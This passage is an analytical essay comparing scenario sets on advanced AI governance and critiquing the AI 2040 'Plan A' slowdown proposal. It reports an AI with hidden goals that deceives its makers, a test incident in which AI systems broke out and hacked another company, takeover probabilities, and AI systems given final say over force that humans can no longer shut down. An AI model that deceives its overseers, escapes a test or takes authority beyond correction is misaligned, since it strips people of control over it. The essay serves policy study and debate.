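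Such measurements will be less useful for deciding between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and that of *Gradual Disempowerment*, since both accept that adoption may take decades. A ministry that replaces its staff over thirty years looks like slow, normal adoption for most of that time. An observer could tell the two futures apart only by watching whether voters can still change the ministry's course after it no longer needs them.

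## How do conditional scenarios treat the governance of advanced AI?

An official who finds both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* believable still has to decide what to do. Three organisations have published sets of scenarios for people in that position, without saying which future to expect.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written at RAND for American policymakers, describes eight futures. *The future of AI* (July 2025), written for Europeans by the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, presents five futures with two endings each. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, offers five futures for use across government.

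| | American set | European set | British set |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Whether one actor or several develop AGI, and who gains from it | Nine yes-or-no factors, which readers see as speed and concentration | Six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5 |
| How the authors chose combinations | They filled every cell of a grid | They struck some out and grouped the rest | They updated a 2023 set that experts had voted on |
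| What stays fixed | AGI is possible and transforms the world | Even today's AI will change society | The British government adopts no new policy |
| Probabilities | None | None | None |
| How far the stories go | The long run after AGI | 2029 to 2032 | 2030, with notes on the years to 2040 |

### Eight futures on a grid

Pavel and colleagues drafted their futures from published research, then revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers, some of them former officials. They looked for the futures with the largest effects, including unlikely ones. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". This warning is a good reason to examine an AGI coup, but it isn't evidence that one is likely.

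| Who gains | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues say the scenarios are meant to demonstrate that centralisation is "a crucial determinant" of the geopolitical outcome. The grid can't demonstrate this, because the same four outcomes (the United States, China, neither and a halt) appear in both columns. Knowing that a single actor will develop AGI therefore doesn't rule out any of them. Any support for the claim has to come from the reasoning within the stories, such as the argument that a lone leader gains a bigger advantage than one leader among several.

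The Mont Fleur group chose conditions and then asked what would follow. Here one axis is the outcome itself, so each story explains how a result chosen beforehand could come about. This guarantees variety and forces American officials to consider futures in which their country loses. However, it does not show which results are easy to reach and which need a long run of coincidences.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

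CFG began with 25 factors. It set aside those that mainly cause other factors or mainly result from them, which left nine. Four concern the technology:

- AI agents can do common office tasks reliably.
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
- Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers have a way to align systems too capable for people to check.

The other five concern who has the technology:

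- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Anyone can download a very powerful model (an "open-weight" model).
- The American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to beat each other.
- At least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have agreed to binding limits.

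Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The four exclusions CFG describes still leave 210, which its staff grouped into ten storylines. Their judgement about which futures were worth distinguishing therefore mattered at least as much as any consistency test.

CFG also excluded some futures for reasons other than consistency. It left out those with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. It also ruled out a state-backed race between the United States and China before AI can automate research, reasoning that governments would not yet treat AI as a security priority. But governments might well start racing earlier for fear of what a rival is about to build.

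A third exclusion probably removes more than CFG intended. CFG rules out futures without a treaty in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone while the American lead over China is under a year. That is correct if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese developer is a year ahead, the United States has no lead, which counts as a lead of under a year. Read literally, the rule therefore excludes Chinese dominance, the future that Pavel and colleagues call Authoritarian Advantage.

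The factors that CFG set aside as results also matter for political regimes. They include mass job loss and a decisive strategic advantage, which CFG defines as AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence. CFG thought superintelligence would probably bring such an advantage, so it did not vary the link between the two separately. Forethought's derivation of a world government depends on the same link, and the gradual loss of citizens' bargaining power depends on machines replacing workers.

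Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts, and their comments changed at least one link in the chain of assumptions. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Some experts thought the rivals might settle into a long, tense balance instead, so the arms-race scenario now has two endings, one for each outcome.

The experts CFG consulted included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Tom Davidson of Forethought. CFG deliberately left out people from industry, but several of its experts had already written about how AI might take over. Any resemblance between its fastest scenario and theirs is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

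CFG considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided against it, preferring to help readers take each future seriously. It did include other numbers. For example, the computing power used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest. CFG chose these rates to fit the stories, so the rates can't be used to check the stories.

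### Five futures without British policy

The first version of the British set, from 2023, had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. For 2026, the Government Office for Science made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, rewrote every scenario and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth.

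The table gives four of the six scores. A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for security means that AI stays under control and does little harm.

| Future | Capability | Distribution | Security | Cooperation | Who controls the leading AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Mostly American developers, with a narrow lead over China |
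| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Many American, European and Chinese providers |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Several American companies, partly steered by their government |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Two American companies, partly steered by their government |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Officially an American public-private partnership, but its AI has hidden goals and runs critical systems |

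The only future rated 5 for capability is rated 1 for security. A department can therefore test its plans against superhuman AI that deceives its makers, but has no scenario in which superhuman AI obeys them. If it did obey, the main political question would be who gives the orders, as it is for the board in Forethought's derivation.

Six factors with five levels each have 15,625 possible combinations, so a pattern across five of them mostly reflects which ones the authors chose. The Government Office for Science nevertheless lists themes that recur "across most or all futures", such as rapid adoption. It says these themes are not predictions but reflect underlying features of the subject. That may be true, but the evidence would have to come from the research behind the scenarios, because the authors themselves wrote the themes into them.

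The project did not set out to estimate likelihoods, but its findings include some estimates. The Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. If so, Open Frontier, a scenario in which many companies compete, is one of the less likely futures. Millett thought scenario writers should state such hidden judgements as numbers.

The scenarios leave out British policy because officials couldn't use a scenario that already included a retraining programme to find out whether they need one. The scenarios therefore describe what happens if the government does nothing new, which becomes less believable as conditions get worse. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, income tax receipts fall, and AI becomes the decisive political issue. Britain must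 also hold a general election by August 2029. A government facing all this would almost certainly act, perhaps drastically.

The Government Office for Science adds that its five futures are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will contain elements of each or move from one to another. This is sensible advice to a planner, but it makes the set almost impossible to prove wrong. It also means the probabilities of the five futures need not add up to 100 per cent.

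### One policy in five futures

For each of the five scenarios, CFG's later report *AI Preparedness* evaluates whether a European government should fund tools for verifying compliance with international agreements on AI. These tools could include chips that reveal where they are being used and for what task, ways to test a model without exposing its design, and training records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

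| Future | Who controls advanced AI | What the tools would do | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Many developers, while open-weight models spread | Little at first, though Europe would have time to build them | Lower |
| Big AI | A few dominant companies | Help to enforce competition law | Moderate |
| Arms Race | Rival American and Chinese projects | Let each side check the other's promises through a third party | Essential |
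| Diplomacy | Developers working under international limits | Show whether everyone is keeping to the limits | Essential |
| Takeoff | AI systems that automate their own development, under doubtful human oversight | Provide reliable records when people can no longer judge the AI's work | Important |

The option was one of more than forty that seven CFG staff members scored from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also judged how each option would perform in each future, said how confident they were in recommending it, and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options, including this one, which it rates as urgent but hard to carry out.

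CFG says all twenty options perform well in every scenario, but its individual assessments are more mixed. It finds hiring AI experts into government useful in all five scenarios, because officials need to understand AI whether they are regulating a monopoly or negotiating a treaty. AI safety research and AI-powered defence against cyberattacks are also useful in all five. Research on making open-weight models hard to misuse is critical in Plateau but less urgent in Big AI, where restrictions already limit such models. Making European factories indispensable partners for AI companies is most valuable in Big AI and less relevant in Takeoff, where rapid automation might bypass them.

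These verdicts are careful opinions, as CFG acknowledges. Its staff wrote the scenarios, helped to write much of the research behind the options and did the scoring. CFG has no model like those used in robust decision making, and a single verdict for each scenario can hide the conditions in which a policy fails. Verification tools, for example, would work only if both the United States and China accepted them, and in an arms race either might refuse. A verdict of "essential" therefore reflects how much the world would need the tools more than how likely anyone would be to use them.

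The scores also take the five futures as given, although CFG believes that today's policies help determine which one occurs. Reliable verification might persuade two rivals to sign a treaty they would otherwise have rejected, replacing an arms race with diplomacy. That could be the strongest argument for building the tools, but the scores omit it because they measure only how the tools perform within each future.

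CFG's summary and conclusion both refer to six very urgent options, but the two sets differ. The summary includes hiring experts and protecting models against misuse, while the conclusion instead includes simpler digital regulation and a stronger position in computer chips. A government that can afford only three or four measures should ask for the reasoning behind the star ratings for urgency.

### When should a plan change?

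In the RAND review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than plan around one expected date. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like 9/11, which governments prepare for without first agreeing on the odds. The comparison works well for cheap measures such as contingency plans. For expensive ones, governments still need at least a rough probability, as the newspaper owners did when they compared building a printing works with renting presses.

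They also want different policies to respond to different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI can do and whether it favours attackers or defenders. Help for workers can wait for observed effects on jobs, while investment in innovation should continue regardless of forecasts. For example, if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, they would want a review of any plan that assumes slow progress.

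CFG's Plateau shows how a trigger might work, because its story has already reached the present. In it, funding for huge data centres gets harder to find from late 2025, and progress has levelled off by late 2026. But the Government Office for Science reports that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. It also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that the length of software task AI completes about half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A plan that relied on Plateau's dates therefore needs revising now, although software is one of the things AI does best, and progress could still stall later, as it does after 2028 in Slow Burn.

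Triggers based on capability can't distinguish between some futures that differ in politically important ways. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, so the same trigger would go off in both. They differ in how many companies lead the field and in whether people still make the decisions. People remain involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy they overrule AI less and less. A ministry could monitor human control by counting how often its staff reject an AI recommendation and how often those rejections turn out to be right.

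A trigger also doesn't help with measures that take longer to prepare than the warning allows. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years, in which case it might arrive before much of the preparation they recommend is finished. Verification tools need years of research, so a government that started on them only after AI had automated half of AI research would probably be too late.

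Sarma and colleagues disclose that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, models from three leading AI companies, drafted the review. Their use of these models is somewhat at odds with their own recommendation that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This doesn't show that the advice is biased, but readers would have more reason to trust it if researchers had reached the same conclusions without those models.

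### What do the sets say about who rules afterwards?

All three sets cover at length how rulers could hold authority, because that is where AI plays a role. They contain much less on how anyone could replace the rulers.

The RAND set reaches furthest into the world after AGI, but its outcome axis compares countries rather than the way each is governed. "The United States gains" could describe a republic whose voters control the government that controls AGI, or a country where a small committee controls AGI and no longer needs voters, a possibility that *AI 2027* leaves open. The grid puts both in the same cell. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may favour technical factors because they interviewed mainly AI experts.

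Several of CFG's endings come closer to describing a new regime. In Silicon Blackmail, a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. One ending of Diplomacy has a stable system of international control that shares out the income from AI, and one ending of Takeoff is called Loss of Control. But the stories stop by 2032, when any such arrangement would be at most a few years old, so they can't show whether it would last.

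The Plateau ending "Decentralised Mayhem" illustrates the problem on a smaller scale. In December 2027, researchers strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and hackers use it to overwhelm shops, delivery networks and city governments. The EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a supranational police force with emergency powers. This moves some authority from national governments to the EU, but the story ends in mid-2029 with no account of who oversees the new force or whether it gives up those powers. Higgs's ratchet suggests that the agency, at least, would survive the crisis.

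The British scenarios stop in 2030, and their notes on the following decade are mostly about growth, jobs and trade. The notes do mention that rising unemployment may require a new social contract, and that the United States might nationalise its leading AI companies. Those on Transformation Economy add that people will probably lose influence as they delegate more decisions to AI, even if the systems remain secure. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument, but the Government Office for Science doesn't go on to describe how Britain would be governed.

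The factors that vary in the three sets of scenarios do not include elections, courts or any other way of removing a ruler. An analyst could add such a factor by asking, for each future, whether people can replace those who hold power over them by controlling the leading AI. In Transformation Economy, the answer would depend on where people live. American voters could elect a government that broke up or took over the two companies. British voters could replace their ministers, but the new ministers would still depend on the same companies.

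## Can a scenario show how to reach a chosen regime?

A writer who wants voters to keep the power to remove their rulers after AGI can make that the end of the story and work backwards. This is called backcasting, and it is the usual way to build a transforming scenario. The writer asks what must already be in place for the regime to exist, then what must be in place before that, and so on back to something people could start today. The writer also checks that someone would be able to take each step and would have a reason to.

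Suppose the opposition in the term-limit country wants every president to leave after two terms, even one who would rather stay, and gives itself twenty years. Working backwards, it might reason like this:

1. By year 20, a president who tries to stay loses in court and leaves.
2. For that to happen, the army must be willing to obey the court, and most judges must owe their posts to somebody other than the president.
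3. Judges serve for many years, so an independent board has to start appointing them by about year 10.
4. Creating the board takes a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of parliament and therefore some of the governing party's votes.
5. The governing party will give up control of the courts only if it expects to lose power soon and wants neutral judges when it does.
6. So before year 10, the opposition has to look likely to win an election.

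The opposition can start on the last step now, and it has a deadline. The exercise can also show that a step depends on its own result. If the president's officials count the votes, the opposition may need independent judges to win the election that is supposed to produce independent judges. It would then have to look for another route, such as a split in the governing party.

Working backwards from the target regime identifies steps it needs, but doesn't show that those steps are enough. The opposition could get its board, and the president could then fill it with friends. Someone has to run the scenario forwards to find such problems.

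### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes a forward test for AI policies. Anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If an actor could still gain by acting differently, the writer has to let it do so or explain why it doesn't. For example, the president would gain by packing the new board, so the opposition needs a rule about who chooses its members.

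Some popular proposals do badly on this test. One is retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. If AI can do all office work, those workers might move to manual jobs, but the writer then has to ask whether there are enough such jobs and how soon AI researchers will automate them too. Another is making AI companies liable for the harm they cause, but the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't settle the vote in *AI 2027* on whether to keep using a possibly disloyal AI. The team accepts that liability might still help with smaller problems or in a different future.

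The team also found a flaw in its plan for the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best programmers. A robust agreement would need ways for each side to check on the other, and much of that technology did not exist. The team therefore added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. It says this also changed its view of what people should work on now.

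The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the method has drawbacks. A story doesn't show which parts its author is sure of or which parts the rest depends on, so critics can waste time on details that don't matter. It takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writing it can make the author more confident even though some parts remain confused. Perhaps the biggest risk is becoming attached to one future, so the team recommends policies that would also work in many others. The team treats a good story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract.

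Another weakness is that one author usually decides how everyone behaves. A reader of the post objected that equilibrium is a poor guide because leaders often act from pride or whim. The team had already written in a note that actors may fail to serve their own interests, but that the writer should make the reasons explicit. Giving reasons helps readers spot a rival's convenient mistake, but it doesn't help the writer predict which mistakes real leaders will make.

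Daniel Kokotajlo, the team's director, would like planners to go further and give somebody the job of trying to make the plan fail. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a legal publication, he cited the Japanese commanders who rehearsed their attack on Midway in 1942. In one war game, the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The commanders dismissed the result because they wrongly assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming.

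### The chain in AI 2040

In *AI 2040* (July 2026), the AI Futures Project tries to pass its own test. The team calls its Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but governments delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is based on the idea that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

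The fullest short account is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself. A second account, by Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, follows the story year by year. Together they give this chain:

| Date | Step | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The American president proposes a deal to slow AI down | Assumed |
| 2029 | China accepts | Argued: China also fears social disruption and rogue AI, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it |
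| 2029–30 | Each country locates and inspects nearly all of the other's AI chips | Argued: few companies make the chips, and most are in enormous buildings |
| 2030–35 | Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate, and developers publish almost all their research | American compliance is assumed, and Chinese compliance is argued from the inspections |
| From 2032 | Citizens receive a dividend as machines take over their work | The money comes from an economic model, and the political will partly from AI advisers that help people to choose well |
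| 2035 | Development pauses at about the level of top human experts | Argued: AI at that level can help with safety research, and people can still contain it |
| 2040 | AI systems get the final say over coups and war, while humans keep ordinary policy | Depends on the safety research having succeeded |

During the pause, the countries would keep the AI systems in guarded data centres and monitor what they do.

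The dividend is very large because the team expects real GDP to grow by about 50 per cent in 2032 alone. Hamamoto reports that it starts that year at $45,000 per American adult and reaches about $1 million by 2035. People outside the United States get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which the team calls a concession to political reality. Astral Codex Ten gives different figures for Americans, $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, and the team has kept revising its text. Several critics find the growth too optimistic. Slower growth would shrink the dividend, but it would also leave more people in work, so the rest of the chain could still hold.

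### What does the American assumption cover?

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". In Alexander's account, America is wise "by narrative fiat", while everyone else acts in their own interests, which includes trying to cheat. This is a reasonable way to advise a government. Plan A treats the government's choices as decisions for its readers, as did the British scenarios, which left out new British policy.

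But the deal depends on decisions by many people in the United States. A president has to propose it, Congress has to fund it, companies have to publish their most valuable research, and later governments have to keep to the deal through the elections of 2032 and 2036. Plan A shows what might follow if Americans did all this. It is much weaker evidence that they could be brought to do it, and backcasting is supposed to examine whether people could be brought to take each step.

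The assumption of a wise America also supports the step that the team argues for most carefully, a deal between the United States and China. Critics doubt that China would sign a deal that kept it permanently behind, or that the United States would sign one that gave up its lead. If both doubts are correct, no deal is possible. Alexander answers the first by arguing that a tie would suit China, but the team can answer the second only by assuming that America is wise.

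Readers can also find it hard to tell which parts of the story are advice. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi reports this complaint from Richard Ngo, who had helped improve the drafts and called the result selectively optimistic. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, pointed to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. Hamamoto says the team's general rule is that carrying out Plan A is a recommendation and the effects that follow are predictions.

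### Who would hold authority in 2040?

Plan A ends in a new regime by the definition used here. Elected politicians still set taxes and run schools, and voters can still replace them, but AI systems make the final decisions on the use of force. In Alexander's example, if someone attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. He expects each country either to give its AI systems its own values or to let companies and individuals do so. He also expects the systems to settle conflicts by bargaining. Final authority would therefore belong to several AI systems.

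Hamamoto says that people hand over so many institutions and so much equipment to the systems that they could no longer shut everything down if they wanted to. Nobody could then replace the systems, or correct the mistake if the evidence for trusting them was wrong. The team argues for accepting this because researchers will have very good evidence by 2040 that the systems can be trusted, and because the humans who now control the weapons may be more dangerous.

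Ordinary policy would also be hard to distinguish from a coup. The president in the term-limit country might remove the limit by a lawful amendment, renew emergency powers through parliament, and let a friendly court approve both. An AI that allowed this would protect the country only from crude coups, while one that refused would be interpreting the constitution and so acting, in effect, as the country's highest court.

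Alexander expects China's paramount leader to go on making day-to-day decisions, so an AI that blocked every coup would protect a dictatorship as well as democracies. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China becomes a democracy partly through a coup, which such an AI might have prevented.

Before the handover, citizens would already have lost much of their bargaining power. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, say that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. A state funded by fees from computers and robots doesn't need its citizens' work, as *Gradual Disempowerment* warned. Kokotajlo proposes spreading advanced AI across many companies and countries, and letting everyone see how developers train it, so that nobody can secretly make it loyal to a president or a chief executive. This would make it harder to seize power with AI, but it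 wouldn't restore citizens' ability to strike, so the dividend would depend on elections continuing to work.

Some critics think the plan endangers freedom well before 2040. The writer Ramez Naam accepts that the team wants to prevent authoritarian rule, but says its controls on research and computing are "a recipe for authoritarianism". thezvi replies that free countries already restrict people more than this during wars and pandemics, and that Naam can reject the plan so easily only because he doubts the danger. This reply describes the disagreement fairly, but it doesn't show that governments would give up the controls once the danger had passed, and their record of giving up emergency powers is mixed.

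### How likely does the team think it is?

The team sketches other courses the United States could take in 2029. Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects and spend the extra time on safety. In Plan C, the leading American company uses part of its lead to work on safety, and Plan C+ adds domestic regulation. Plan D is to race at nearly full speed, and Plan S is to halt AI progress for at least several years.

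Eli Lifland compared the plans in a supplement to the scenario. The first two columns of figures are his own estimates, assuming the country attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five team members. All the figures come from Hamamoto, who reproduces Lifland's table.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
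|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: halt | Not given | Not given | Included in "Other" |

Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20 per cent for Plan A instead of 3–15. Their figure covers Plan A "or something like it", which should be more likely than Plan A alone. It also comes from an interview recorded in late July, when at least one member of the team had become more hopeful. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo raised Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and lowered Plan D from 30 to 20 after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's systems broke out of a test and hacked another company. Both new figures fall outside the ranges in the table, so the table probably records the team's earlier views.

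By any of these figures, the team considers its own plan unlikely. If Plan A has a 3–15 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 42 per cent chance of leading to a great future, the chance of both is about 1 to 6 per cent. The particular regime described for 2040 must be even less likely, since a great future could have other arrangements.

A low probability is a weaker objection to a recommendation than to a forecast. A recommendation depends more on how much the plan would improve things and whether anyone can make it more likely. By Lifland's estimates, shifting five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of a great future by 1.6 percentage points. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He also helped write the plan he ranks first, so estimates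 from people who did not work on it would be useful.

Even success would be dangerous. Lifland's figures imply a 28 per cent chance of an AI takeover under Plan A, and Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent. Kokotajlo compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse.

### Would political leaders accept the premises?

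A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that the story depends on unlisted political assumptions. For the story to work, leading politicians must believe by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy is therefore inseparable from policy towards China. The commenter thinks that most politicians see AI policy and China policy as unrelated, and that superintelligence sounds absurd to a typical presidential candidate.

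Kokotajlo has partly conceded the point. He told Lawfare that he may regret writing a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because voters want regulation regardless of what China does, and then invite China to do the same. This requires less of politicians, who could act on worries about jobs or hacking without believing in superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox also cite his argument that Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Politicians who worry about falling behind would still need to be convinced of this.

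thezvi replies more generally that policies look impossible until a crisis makes them normal, as lockdowns did in 2020. That is true, but a crisis can make many policies possible, including Plan B.

Vitalik Buterin suggests that people with different expectations could agree in advance that certain events, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, would make them much more open to a slowdown. Those who expect no such event would lose little by agreeing, while those who expect one would get a commitment. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, because developers have already crossed several supposed red lines.

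### Why wouldn't the government take over the companies?

The same commenter asks why no American government in the story nationalises the AI companies. Many voters dislike the companies, the law already gives the president wide powers over industry for defence, and a takeover is easier to explain in a campaign than a treaty about computer chips. The commenter doubts that a government which thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify a deal with China would leave it to private companies.

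Plan B does include something close to nationalisation. Hamamoto describes the major American developers' staff, computers and methods going into one project under the president's ultimate control. Kokotajlo also sees this danger in Plan A. He told Lawfare that if all the leading companies are in one country, its government could nationalise them and "now one man controls all the AIs". That is one reason he wants other countries to catch up.

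Catching up takes years, though, and in 2029 most of the leading companies would still be American. A president who took them over then would gain enormous power, so the team's own question about equilibrium needs an answer at that point, and the only answer available is that America chooses wisely. But the commenter goes too far in saying that private ownership can't be combined with a treaty, because international inspectors have checked privately owned chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the 1990s.

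### Would the agreement last?

Alexander raises this problem himself. The United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons under two successive treaties for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the second in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while Plan A has to last eleven. Two examples are too few for a base rate, but if each of the US presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 has an 80 per cent chance of producing a government that keeps the deal, the deal has only a 64 per cent chance of surviving both, before counting the chance that China leaves.

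The team tries to prevent the deal from collapsing, but also plans for that outcome. New data centres would go where the rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its own machines to stop the rival from taking them, and the race would restart with roughly the computing power of 2029. One critic can't imagine Canadian voters allowing this, especially if they learned that the planners had chosen Canada because it would be easy to invade.

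The risk of decay is also the team's main reason for preferring Plan A to Plan S. The team argues that an indefinite halt would eventually fail, whereas Plan A uses the time to make AI that people can trust. Nate Soares of MIRI would still prefer a halt, because he expects people and AI systems working together on safety to reach wrong answers and proceed anyway. He thinks Plan A might at least produce evidence that convinces leaders to stop.

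The choice between the two plans is less clear than it looks. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if the safety research hasn't succeeded. An indefinite pause would have the same weakness as Plan S, and far more capable AI would already be in use when the agreement failed. Plan A therefore depends on finishing the research before the treaty fails. Kokotajlo hopes that a billion fast AI researchers could finish it in a few years, but overall he expects that people won't solve the problem in time.

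### Could better algorithms defeat limits on chips?

Inspectors can count chips, but they have no similar way to track new methods of training AI. If researchers find a much more efficient one, a project with a few hidden chips could do what now takes a data centre the size of a town. Alexander accepts that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous system, no country could verify that the others were keeping to the deal.

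He says the team expects inspectors to miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become a serious threat. Kokotajlo's rough rule is that ten times as much computing power makes AI research three times faster. By that rule, if a discovery made every chip ten times as productive, beyond the progress the estimate already allows for, ten years would shrink to a little over three. The secret project would then finish in the early 2030s, years before the handover.

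The team proposes steering companies towards improving AI with bigger data centres instead of cleverer methods. Hamamoto's reason is that people can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it has leaked. Yet the plan also requires developers to publish almost everything they discover. This would help regulators notice a dangerous method early, but it would also give the method to anyone with hidden chips.

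How much this matters depends on whether a far more efficient method exists and how soon someone finds it, and nobody knows either. Alexander thinks governments could easily slow such progress but might need authoritarian measures to stop it. If the discovery came in 2033, governments would have to either let the agreement fail or monitor what people do on ordinary computers, and that monitoring would create a different regime from the one the plan aimed for.
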